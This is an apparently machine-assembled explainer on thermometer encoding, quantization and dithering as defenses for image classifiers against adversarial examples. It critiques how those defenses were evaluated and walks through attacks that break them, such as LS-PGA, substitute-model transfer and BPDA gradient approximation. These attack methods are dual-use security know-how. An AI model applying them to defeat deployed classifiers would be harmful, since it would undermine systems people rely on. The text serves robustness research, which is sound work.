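# Thermometer encoding and input discretization as defenses against adversarial examples

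## How pixels are turned into discrete codes, and why this was expected to help

Thermometer encoding writes the brightness of a pixel as a row of zeros and ones before an image classifier processes it. It is a form of input discretization, which replaces each pixel value with one of a small set of codes. Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed it in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reported that accuracy under the strongest attack then known rose from 50.00% to 79.16%. They hoped that rounding a pixel would wipe out small changes to it, and that a stepped, nonlinear code would fix a weakness that neural networks appear to share with much simpler linear models.

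### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Adversarial changes to an image can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file on the scale their classifier used. The classifier had correctly labelled the original photograph a panda. It labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

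To compare defenses, researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image. The usual limit is a budget, ε, which is the most any single pixel value may change, though all of them may change at once. It is called an ℓ∞ budget because the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. An 8-bit file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows each value to move up or down by as many as eight levels.

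Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Nobody can test every altered image within the budget, so published robust accuracy is measured against particular attacks. Other attacks may cause more errors, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the share of images the model would classify correctly under all attacks.

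In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and the defense. Such attacks mostly rely on the gradient, which gives how fast the model's loss (a numerical measure of its error) changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel value by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from its original, PGD moves it back within that limit.

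A transfer attack needs no access to the target's weights. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes how the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples on it, and then uses them on the target. This often succeeds because models tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples even when their architectures and training data differ. It can succeed even when the target has no usable gradient, since the attacker differentiates only the substitute.

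The main defense is adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, using the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Their network's error rate on these adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues later used projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, instead, and this version became the standard.

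Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is now about 74 to 75% under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. The top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench had 73.71% as of April 2026, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 74.97%. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% for a model with random internal states, but they used a different version of AutoAttack and do not treat the figures as directly comparable. The 2018 model of Madry and colleagues has 44.04% on the leaderboard, and an ordinarily trained network has zero.

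Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the 73.71% entry, tested people on the attacked images that its best model misclassified, and people misclassified many of them too. Robustness also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

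### How small changes add up

Why should a change of 0.03 per pixel matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a calculation about linear models. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image, the score changes by w·η. Within the budget, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving each pixel by +ε where its weight is positive and by −ε where its weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Every product is then positive, and the total change is

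w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget caps the change to any one pixel, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At a budget of 8/255 the score can move by about 96 times the average weight, although no single pixel contributes more than 0.031 times its own weight.

Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights all have the same size and each pixel moves by +ε or −ε at random, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. For a CIFAR-10 image, the shift is about 1.7 times the weight, which is about 55 times smaller than an attacker can produce. This explains how a classifier can tolerate a noisy photograph and still fail on one with a deliberately aligned change that is much harder to see.

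The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after the worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. The popular rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If the whole network is close to linear over the range an attacker can reach, small pixel changes should add up and fool it in the same way. Their evidence was that the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels, fooled a wide variety of networks. This is good but indirect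 evidence, because a single gradient step can also succeed on a function that curves a good deal within the attacker's budget.

Making the network more nonlinear would be a natural remedy, but highly nonlinear networks are hard to train. According to Goodfellow, training requires changes to the weights to have large and predictable effects, while defense requires changes to the input to have small or unpredictable ones. The proposed solution was to make only the input step extremely nonlinear and leave the hidden layers unchanged.

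### Four ways to write a pixel value

Quantization, the simplest form of discretization, rounds a pixel value to one of a few numbers, so the result is still a single number. With ten evenly spaced levels, the range from 0 to 1 splits into ten buckets of width 0.1, and each value becomes the midpoint of its bucket. For example, 0.13 lies in the second bucket and becomes 0.15, while 0.66 lies in the seventh and becomes 0.65.

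Nearest-codeword replacement generalizes quantization. It replaces each pixel with the closest value in a codebook, a fixed set of allowed values called codewords. The codewords need not be evenly spaced, and one can fit them to the images at hand. With a hypothetical codebook of 0.02, 0.10, 0.17, 0.25, 0.38, 0.50, 0.62, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.97, a pixel value of 0.13 becomes 0.10 and 0.66 becomes 0.62. If the codewords are the ten bucket midpoints, the method is the same as quantization.

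One-hot encoding represents a pixel's value as a vector with one position per bucket. The position for the bucket containing that value is 1, and all others are 0.

Thermometer encoding also produces a binary vector, but with a 1 for every level that the value exceeds, much as the liquid in a thermometer covers every mark below the current temperature. With l levels, bit k is 1 if x exceeds k/l, for k from 1 to l. The value 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, so its first six bits are 1. (The last bit is always 0, since no pixel value exceeds 1.)

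| Pixel value | Quantization | Nearest codeword | One-hot encoding | Thermometer encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0010000000 | 1100000000 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |

Buckman and colleagues fill the vector from the other end, with ones from the pixel's bucket onward, so 0.66 becomes 0000001111. This flips every bit and leaves the distances between codes unchanged. Their paper's printed rule for choosing a bucket selects the largest index, but its examples use the smallest.

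Thermometer codes keep nearby pixel values closer together than distant ones, while one-hot codes do not. Any two distinct one-hot codes differ in exactly two positions, where one or the other has its 1, so the code for 0.13 is as far from the code for its neighbour, 0.23, as from the code for 0.66. Thermometer codes differ by one bit for each level separating the values, which gives one bit between 0.13 and 0.23 and five between 0.13 and 0.66. The straight-line distance between thermometer codes grows as the square root of the number of differing bits.

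The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* motivates the thermometer code by arguing that one-hot codes suit categories with no natural order, whereas neighbouring brightness levels are more alike than distant ones. The choice of code also affects training. With a one-hot code, only the pixels that fall in a given bucket train that bucket's weight, while with a thermometer code, every pixel brighter than k/l trains the weight for bit k.

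### Rounding the perturbation away

The first reason to expect discretization to help was that it can remove small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an 8-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, and that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of its input. Discretization with few levels deliberately makes that precision coarser. If a perturbation leaves every pixel in its original bucket, the classifier receives the same code it would have received from the clean image.

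Quantization removes a perturbation only if the pixel's value stays in the same bucket. With ten levels and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move 0.66 anywhere between about 0.629 and 0.691. All of these values round to 0.65, so the attack on that pixel fails. But the attacker can push 0.13 down to about 0.099, just across the boundary at 0.1. Quantization then returns 0.05 instead of 0.15, which turns a change of 0.031 into a change of 0.10. An attacker who knows the boundaries can choose to move the pixels whose changes will be magnified in this way.

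MNIST is a favourable case for discretization. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that its images are "essentially binary", since each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink. A single threshold at 0.5 separates the two, and a pixel close to 0 or 1 would have to change by nearly half the full range to cross it.

### Breaking the linearity

The second hope has nothing to do with discarding information. It concerns what the first layer of a network can compute from a pixel.

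A unit in that layer multiplies a raw pixel value x by a single weight w, so its response to x is a straight line with slope w. A change from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore has exactly the same effect on the unit as a change from 0.8 to 0.9. With quantization, the response still follows this line, apart from the small steps that rounding creates, because the unit still multiplies the rounded value by a single weight.

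With a one-hot code, the same unit has a separate weight for each of the ten buckets, u₁ to u₁₀. Multiplying the code by the weights selects the weight for the pixel's bucket, so a pixel of 0.13 contributes u₂ and a pixel of 0.66 contributes u₇. These two weights are independent. The workshop version compares this to a language model looking up a word in a table. The unit can respond strongly to mid-grey and ignore both black and white, which it couldn't do with a single weight on the raw pixel.

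A thermometer code allows the same flexibility, but its weights add up. The value 0.13 contributes v₁, and 0.66 contributes v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆. Each weight is the change in contribution from one level to the next, and it can be positive or negative and of any size.

With 16 levels, these extra weights enlarged the inventors' CIFAR-10 network by only 0.08%. In the workshop version, they argue that such a small increase in capacity is unlikely to explain the gain in robustness.

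This rationale holds even with 256 levels. An 8-bit image has only 256 possible values per colour, so a code with 256 levels loses no information. Quantizing to 256 levels would leave the image unchanged and would not round away any perturbation that an 8-bit file can store. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still reach eight levels on either side of the original. But the encoding completely changes the first layer, because each level now acts through its own weights. PixelRNN, a model that generates images one pixel at a time, had already used one-hot codes with 256 values successfully, which suggested that networks could learn from such input.

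The codes allow a nonlinear response but do not enforce one. If training sets all the thermometer weights of a pixel to the same value, the response rises in equal steps and is almost linear, as it was without the code. The same happens with a one-hot code if its weights rise evenly from bucket to bucket. The network also still sums over pixels, so an attacker who knows the weights can pick the most harmful level within reach for each pixel, and thousands of these changes still add up. For the second hope to come true, training has to produce weights that change little between neighbouring levels in the directions an attacker would exploit. The mathematics of the code does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

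### The missing gradient

Discretization also removes the gradients that many attacks rely on, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Each code is a step function of the pixel value, so its derivative is zero inside a bucket and undefined at the boundaries. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss back to the pixels, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The fast gradient sign method and PGD then have no direction to follow. Wiyatno and colleagues list this as a case of "shattered gradients", in which a non-differentiable operation makes a model's gradients hard to compute.

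A failed attack of this kind is no evidence that the model is robust, because there may be harmful images within the perturbation budget that the usual attack cannot find. The inventors of thermometer encoding knew that standard attacks would fail on discretized inputs, so they designed new ones to test their models and to use in adversarial training. How far a high robustness score can be trusted therefore depends on how good the new attacks are.

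The same difficulty still misleads researchers. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified the adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. They reported a record 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the best known figure for the modified network, slightly below the original network's accuracy, after an attack that ran the real operation forward and used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients.

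## The inventors' own tests of one-hot and thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues designed two attacks to test encoded models, called discrete gradient ascent and logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Both work because only the encoding step blocks the gradient, and the rest of the network is a differentiable function of the bits it receives. An attacker who knows the weights can compute how fast the loss would change if a bit moved slightly away from 0 or 1, and can search over codes instead of pixel values.

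### Searching over buckets

To stay within the budget, both attacks consider only reachable buckets, which are those containing at least one value within ε of the original pixel. Any combination of reachable buckets corresponds to a real image that the attacker is allowed to submit.

On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.031 and the codes had 16 levels, so each bucket was 0.0625 wide. An attacker can move a pixel value anywhere within an interval of length 0.062, slightly less than the width of one bucket. Unless the pixel is nearly black or nearly white, this interval almost always contains exactly one bucket boundary, so the attacker can either leave the value in its bucket or push it into one neighbouring bucket. An image has 3,072 values. With two options for each, the number of possible coded images has 925 digits, so no attack can try them all.

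A pixel value of 0.66 lies in the eleventh bucket, which runs from 0.625 to 0.6875, and its thermometer code is ten ones followed by six zeros. The attacker can change the pixel to any value from 0.629 to 0.691. The top of that range lies in the twelfth bucket, whose code has eleven ones, so the attacker's only choice for this pixel is whether the eleventh bit is 0 or 1.

Discrete gradient ascent starts by putting every pixel into a random reachable bucket. It then estimates how much harm each reachable bucket would do, meaning how much the loss would rise if the pixel moved there:

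estimated harm of bucket j = g·(cⱼ − c)

Here c is the pixel's current code, cⱼ is the code of bucket j, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit. The attack moves every pixel to the bucket with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If our pixel is in bucket 11, the estimated harm of bucket 12 is the gradient for the eleventh bit. The pixel moves if that number is positive and stays if it is negative.

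This method's weakness is its large steps. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a bit, but here the bit jumps from 0 to 1, and thousands of other pixels may jump at the same time. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong, and the attack may jump back at the next step.

LS-PGA takes smaller steps by allowing a pixel to be partly in one bucket and partly in another while the search is running. It works as follows:

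1. Give each reachable bucket of each pixel a score, called a logit, with a random starting value. Exclude all other buckets.
2. Turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax with temperature T: the share of bucket j is pⱼ = exp(uⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(uₖ/T), where uⱼ is its logit.
3. Blend the buckets' codes in these proportions and feed the blend to the network.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and move the logits uphill.
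5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, put each pixel into the bucket with the highest logit and write out that bucket's true code.

Suppose the logits for our pixel start at u₁₁ = 0.4 and u₁₂ = −0.2, with T = 1. The softmax gives bucket 12 a share of p₁₂ ≈ 0.35. The two codes differ only in the eleventh bit, so the blended code has ten ones, then 0.35, then five zeros. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the eleventh bit. By the chain rule, the gradient for u₁₂ is g·p₁₁·p₁₂/T, and the gradient for u₁₁ is its negative.

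If g is positive, u₁₂ should rise and u₁₁ should fall. If each step moves both by 0.2 (a size chosen here for illustration), the eleventh bit is 0.45 after one step and 0.55 after two. If g stays positive for seven steps, u₁₁ ends at −1.0, u₁₂ ends at 1.2, and the bit reaches 0.90. The attack then selects bucket 12 and sets the bit to 1. A real pixel value of 0.69 has this code and is within 0.031 of the original 0.66.

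A high temperature strengthens the signal that reaches the logits but produces blends that the network never receives in normal use. At T = 0.1, the same starting logits would give the eleventh bit a value of about 0.002, which is almost a true code. But the factor p₁₁·p₁₂/T would shrink from 0.23 to 0.025, so the logits would receive about a ninth of the signal. The loss can be high for a blend and much lower for the true code that replaces it at the end, so an attack that greatly raises the loss on blends can still return a harmless image.

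### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

On CIFAR-10, the inventors trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with more channels per layer than an ordinary residual network. They ran their attacks for 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. They also used these attacks for adversarial training, so the models with encoded inputs were trained and tested on the same kind of adversarial example.

The white-box results on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training were:

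| Input to the network | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|
| Plain pixel values | 41.78% |
| Quantized pixel values | 42.09% |
| One-hot codes | 67.83% |
| Thermometer codes | 79.16% |
| Plain pixel values, as reported by Madry and colleagues | 50.0% |

*Thermometer Encoding* mainly compares its new model with what was then the best published result, from Madry and colleagues. The gain over the inventors' own plain model is larger, at 37 points. The inventors also reported that the encoding did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Eight years later, a robust accuracy of 79.16% would still be above the best reported for CIFAR-10 at about this budget, even though the encoding is only a small change to the network.

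Quantization, by contrast, gained 0.31 points over plain pixels. That is 31 images in a test set of 10,000, well within sampling error. The gain was small because, with 16 levels and a budget of 0.031, an attacker can push nearly every pixel value across a bucket boundary. Rounding then removes very little of the perturbation and magnifies the change to any pixel that crosses. Rounding away small changes therefore cannot account for the result at this setting.

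A quantized pixel and a thermometer-coded pixel carry the same information, since each identifies one of 16 buckets, but the thermometer model scored 37 points higher. If the measurement is right, the whole gain came from how the network processes the encoding, as the inventors had predicted in their argument about nonlinearity.

The 11-point gap between one-hot and thermometer codes is harder to explain with that argument, because both codes give the first layer the same flexibility, so a network using one could compute whatever a network using the other computes. The choice of code does affect both training and LS-PGA. It affects LS-PGA because blending two neighbouring codes changes two bits in one-hot encoding but only one in thermometer encoding.

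Without any adversarial training, the thermometer model kept 50.50% accuracy under attack and the plain model 1.66%. Taken at face value, these results mean that thermometer encoding did as much for robustness as the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. But the model had never seen an attacked image, and ordinary training does not reward a network for giving neighbouring levels similar weights. One possible explanation for the high score is that the attack worked poorly on encoded inputs.

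The table cannot separate these possibilities because the models did not all face the same attack. Ordinary PGD can follow the plain model's gradient directly to its pixels. With the coded models, the attacker has to work with blended codes and then convert them back.

Training with LS-PGA makes this worse. Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on the images that the training attack finds. The loss can fall because the network classifies all the images within the budget correctly, or because seven steps of LS-PGA now end at images it classifies correctly while others within the budget would still fool it. In either case, the network would score well in a test with seven steps of LS-PGA.

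On MNIST, the best robust accuracy rose only from 93.20% to 94.30%, and all the adversarially trained models, plain or encoded, were within about a percentage point of each other. The usual MNIST attack budget of 0.3 is about ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, but it is still too small to turn a black pixel white. With 16 levels, an attacker can move a fully black pixel only within the lowest five buckets and a fully white pixel only within the highest five, so the two ranges do not overlap. A plain network can learn to separate them during adversarial training, which leaves little for the encoding to add. The inventors also tested CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers, and reported that thermometer models were consistently more accurate under attack on these datasets too.

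### Levels, curvature and larger budgets

The inventors varied the number of levels and got the best result with 16. The choice fixes how many buckets an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can use, as simple arithmetic shows for pixels away from the ends of the scale:

| Levels | Bucket width | Buckets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | usually 1, sometimes 2 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1 or 2, about equally often |
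| 16 | 0.0625 | almost always 2 |
| 32 | 0.03125 | almost always 3 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 16 or 17 |

The best setting was the one at which almost every pixel can move by exactly one bucket. If the defense worked mainly by rounding, coarser codes should do better, since half of all pixel values cannot leave their bucket with 8 levels and three quarters cannot with 4. The result is further evidence against rounding as the main mechanism, but it is weak because very coarse codes also destroy detail that the classifier needs. The sweep has the same limitation as the main results, because the number of levels at which the chosen attack does worst need not be the one at which the model is most robust.

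As direct evidence for their explanation, the inventors plotted how the networks respond as an image is changed further from the original. Goodfellow and colleagues had used such plots in 2014 to argue that ordinary networks are close to linear. The boundary between correct and incorrect classification looked nearly straight for plain networks but visibly curved for thermometer models. The inventors concluded that the encoding helps networks find more nonlinear decision boundaries.

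These plots support the claim that the encoding changes the shape of the function, but they are weaker evidence of robustness. Each covers one or two directions out of 3,072, and an attacker can choose any other. Curvature can keep small changes from adding up, as the inventors hoped, but it also makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. These two effects look alike in a test, because a gradient attack on a strongly curved function can stall even when harmful images are close by.

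When the inventors attacked their adversarially trained models with a larger ε than they had used in training, accuracy collapsed. This doesn't contradict the reported results, which concern attacks within the training ε, and a defender who expects larger perturbations can train on them. The drop was probably abrupt because the code gives each bucket its own weights. In a plain network, a first-layer unit responds twice as much to a change of 2ε as to a change of ε. In a coded network, a larger ε lets a pixel reach new buckets with different weights, and adversarial training never required the network to handle a pixel that moves that far.

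### Learned thresholds and coarser rounding

Inventors of later input discretization methods also tested their own proposals, some with much weaker attacks than LS-PGA. In *Spartan Networks*, Menet, Gagnon and colleagues (2018) had the network learn the thresholds of the thermometer code. Each filter in the first layer multiplies a pixel by a learned weight, adds a learned constant, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero and 0 otherwise. This compares the pixel with a threshold, so several filters with different thresholds produce a thermometer code. Since the step has no useful gradient, training replaces its slope with that of a smooth curve, such as the arctangent. A small penalty on active outputs pushes the layer to pass on as little as possible. One of the trained networks switched off two of its four filters and reduced the digits to pure black and white.

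Menet and colleagues tested three such networks, only on MNIST. They attacked them with adversarial examples generated on a substitute model using the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.3, a Spartan network was about 20 points more accurate than an ordinary network under attack, but about half a point less accurate on clean digits.

One of the networks still recognized digits beyond ε = 0.5, which shows how weak the attack was, although the authors took it as a sign of resistance. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can set every pixel of every image to the same mid-grey. The images are then identical, so no classifier can get more than about 11% of them right, the share of the most common digit. The authors also explain that this network responds only to pixels above a cutoff of about 0.9. An attacker who knew this could subtract slightly more than 0.1 from every pixel, and the first layer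 would pass on a blank image.

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, returned to plain rounding, with only four levels. They replaced each 8-bit value with the midpoint of its bucket (32, 96, 160 or 224) and trained an AlexNet on these values. Using four levels instead of 256 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.9% to 82%, but without adversarial training the four-level model kept 79.1% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 and 79.3% at 16/255. With adversarial training, it kept 82.7% at both budgets. The patterns were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

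The inventors described their attacks as white-box, with the discretization known to the attacker. However, they used only the single-step fast gradient sign method and did not explain how its gradient passes through the rounding. This attack was too weak to test even ordinary models. Their 8-bit network, trained without adversarial examples, was still 61.1% accurate at a perturbation size of 8/255, where stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to zero.

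There may be another problem with these results. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 did not reduce accuracy further, but at 32/255 accuracy fell from 79.3% to 39.6%. A bucket is 64 levels wide, so its midpoint is 32 levels from the boundary. If the attack changed images that were already rounded, and the model then rounded them again, budgets of 8 and 16 levels could not move any pixel out of its bucket.

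The MNIST results fit this reading closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoint of a bucket is 0.125 from the nearest boundary and 0.375 from the next. Panda and colleagues measured accuracy of 97.4% at ε = 0.1, 35.4% at 0.2 and 35.3% at 0.3. Accuracy dropped once ε exceeded 0.125 and barely changed between 0.2 and 0.3, which are both below 0.375.

Real photographs also contain pixel values away from the midpoints. If pixel values were spread evenly over the 256 levels, a budget of 16 levels would let an attacker push about 37% of them across a boundary, and rounding would turn each small change into a jump of 64 levels. The attack's starting point therefore probably explains the near-perfect results at 8/255 and 16/255. Panda and colleagues acknowledged that resisting multi-step attacks and larger budgets would require adversarial training, but they ran no multi-step attack.

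### Dithering, with an adaptive attack

Researchers still propose coarse rounding, and recent tests are more demanding. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) applied it to the input images of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that other systems reuse without retraining. They used Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each value to the nearest of K levels, and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. This keeps the average brightness of each area roughly right even when K is very small. Some versions then blur the image to smooth out the resulting speckle.

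Their budget was 3/255, less than half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and each attack took 50 steps. The strongest, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of an image, so that the perturbation is more likely to survive processing. These were the results for classifying photographs from the PascalVOC dataset:

| Processing before the network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SIA |
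|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| Dithering to 3 levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |
| Dithering to 20 levels | 94.89% | 7.86% | 0.66% |

Dithering was better than plain rounding on both clean and attacked images with three levels, but had almost no benefit with 20. However, the attacker in these tests computed every perturbation on the undefended network, without knowing about the dithering. Blurring alone also raised accuracy under SIA from 0.39% to 69.72%. A blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels with an exact gradient, so it does not hinder an attacker who includes it in the gradient calculation.

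Belousov and colleagues therefore added an adaptive attack, which takes the defense into account. At each step it rounds the image to some number of levels, either always or with probability one half, and computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. Over all the settings they tried, accuracy for dithering to three levels followed by blur fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%. They concluded that the defense remains effective against an informed attacker.

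The inventors' own control results cast doubt on this. The undefended network kept 91.61% accuracy against the attack that rounded at every step, but only 0.39% against the version without rounding. Half of the adaptive settings therefore used an attack that fails even against an undefended network. They attribute the failure to the constant rounding, which constrains the gradients too much.

The attack settings that imitated the defense most closely were among the least effective. Rounding to three levels at every step, as the defended system does, left accuracy at 89.91%, ten points higher than under the attack that ignored the defense. An attacker can always ignore a defense, so a well-built adaptive attack should never do worse than an attack that ignores it. The attack, as the paper describes it, also omits the blur, which accounts for much of the protection. The 2.2-point drop is therefore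 a poor estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve.

In the inventors' table, seven steps of LS-PGA failed to fool the thermometer-encoded model on 79.16% of the test images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that transferred adversarial examples had cut the accuracy to 67% in the inventors' own evaluation, so LS-PGA had missed harmful images within the budget.

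## Attacks by transfer and by approximate gradients

The first signs of trouble were in the inventors' own tables. Buckman and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained thermometer models in two ways, with LS-PGA and with adversarial examples that they had built on other models. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the transferred examples did more damage:

| Thermometer model | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under transfer |
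|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 levels | 69.37% | 51.82% |
| SVHN | 94.77% | 48.67% |

The best white-box attack fools the model on at least as many images as any transfer attack, because a white-box attacker knows everything a transfer attacker knows and can always ignore the target's weights, train a substitute and attack that instead. If a transfer attack does better in a test, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples that exist, and the difference between the two success rates is a lower bound on the share of images it missed.

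For the CIFAR-10 model with 16 levels, that difference is 11.2 points, or 1,120 of the 10,000 test images. If an attacker ran both attacks and kept whichever succeeded, accuracy would be at most 67.96%, and it could be as low as 47.12% if the two attacks fooled entirely different images. With 64 levels, transfer alone lowered accuracy to within two points of the 50.0% that Madry and colleagues had reported without any encoding. On SVHN, transfer roughly halved the model's nearly perfect accuracy.

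*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this reversal among five signs that a defense is hiding its gradients rather than resisting attack. The other four are:

- a single-step attack does better than a multi-step one;
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not produce more errors.

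The four-level network of Panda and colleagues showed the last of these, since doubling the budget left its accuracy unchanged.

There was no reversal on CIFAR-100, where LS-PGA did more damage than the transfer attack. This weakly supports the CIFAR-100 result, because a transfer attack can easily be weaker than a poor white-box attack. Transferred examples fool a model only when it makes the same mistakes as the substitute model.

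### Training a substitute to copy the target

An ordinary substitute learns the same task as the target but may learn a rather different function. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, trained substitutes to copy the target directly. Their attacker can submit images and read the target's class scores, the ten numbers that the network then turns into probabilities. The attacker doesn't know the weights, or even that the target encodes its input.

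The attacker first makes several copies of the images to be altered and adds random noise to each copy, with a wider range of noise each time. The attacker runs all the copies through the target and records the class scores, then trains a substitute to reproduce them by minimizing the squared difference between its scores and the target's. Because the substitute is an ordinary differentiable network, the attacker can use its gradient to search for small harmful changes. After each step, the attacker tries the altered image on the target and keeps the smallest change that fools it.

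The noise shows the substitute how the target's scores change in the neighbourhood of each image. This is especially useful against a discretized input, because a tiny change usually leaves every pixel in its bucket and so has no visible effect. Larger random changes push many pixels across boundaries, and the substitute can learn the overall trend from them. On an ordinary MNIST classifier, noise about halved the perturbation the attack needed, from an average length of 3.10 to 1.57. A full white-box attack needed 1.25. (These are ℓ2 lengths, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

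Hashemi and colleagues then attacked an adversarially trained thermometer model for CIFAR-10, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had trained and released. They used 100 test images that the model classified correctly:

| Substitutes | Images fooled | Average ℓ2 length of the change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96–99% | 3.45–3.54 | 51 seconds |
| Two | 99% | 2.96–3.14 | 56–58 seconds |
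| Four | 100% | 2.79 | 69 seconds |

The attack had a 100% success rate but no ℓ∞ budget. The inventors claimed robustness to changes of up to 0.031 per value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.72. The average successful change was longer, so it must have exceeded the budget. Even if spread evenly, it would have been about 0.05 per value. The experiment does show that the missing gradient is no real obstacle, since an attacker can learn a usable one from the model's outputs, but it provides no robust accuracy to compare with the inventors' 79.16%.

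### Inventing a slope for a step function

Athalye and colleagues attacked the target model directly, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The encoding is the only step without a useful derivative, so they replaced its derivative with an approximation and left everything else unchanged.

A gradient computation starts with a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss. The backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse, multiplying derivatives, until it reaches the pixels. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the defense's derivative with that of a smooth function that roughly resembles the defense.

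For rounding, the obvious stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A rounded pixel q(x) is close to the original x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The attacker therefore computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one:

gradient of L(q(x)) at x ≈ gradient of L at q(x),

where L is the loss.

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.18 rounds to 0.15. Suppose the loss would rise if the network received a brighter value there, and PGD takes steps of 0.01. The true derivative of the rounding is zero, so PGD would not move the pixel if it used that. With the stand-in, the first step moves the pixel to 0.19, which still rounds to 0.15, so the network's input doesn't change. The third step takes the pixel to 0.21, past the boundary at 0.2, and the network now receives 0.25. The pixel has moved by 0.03, within the budget, and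 the rounded value has moved by 0.10.

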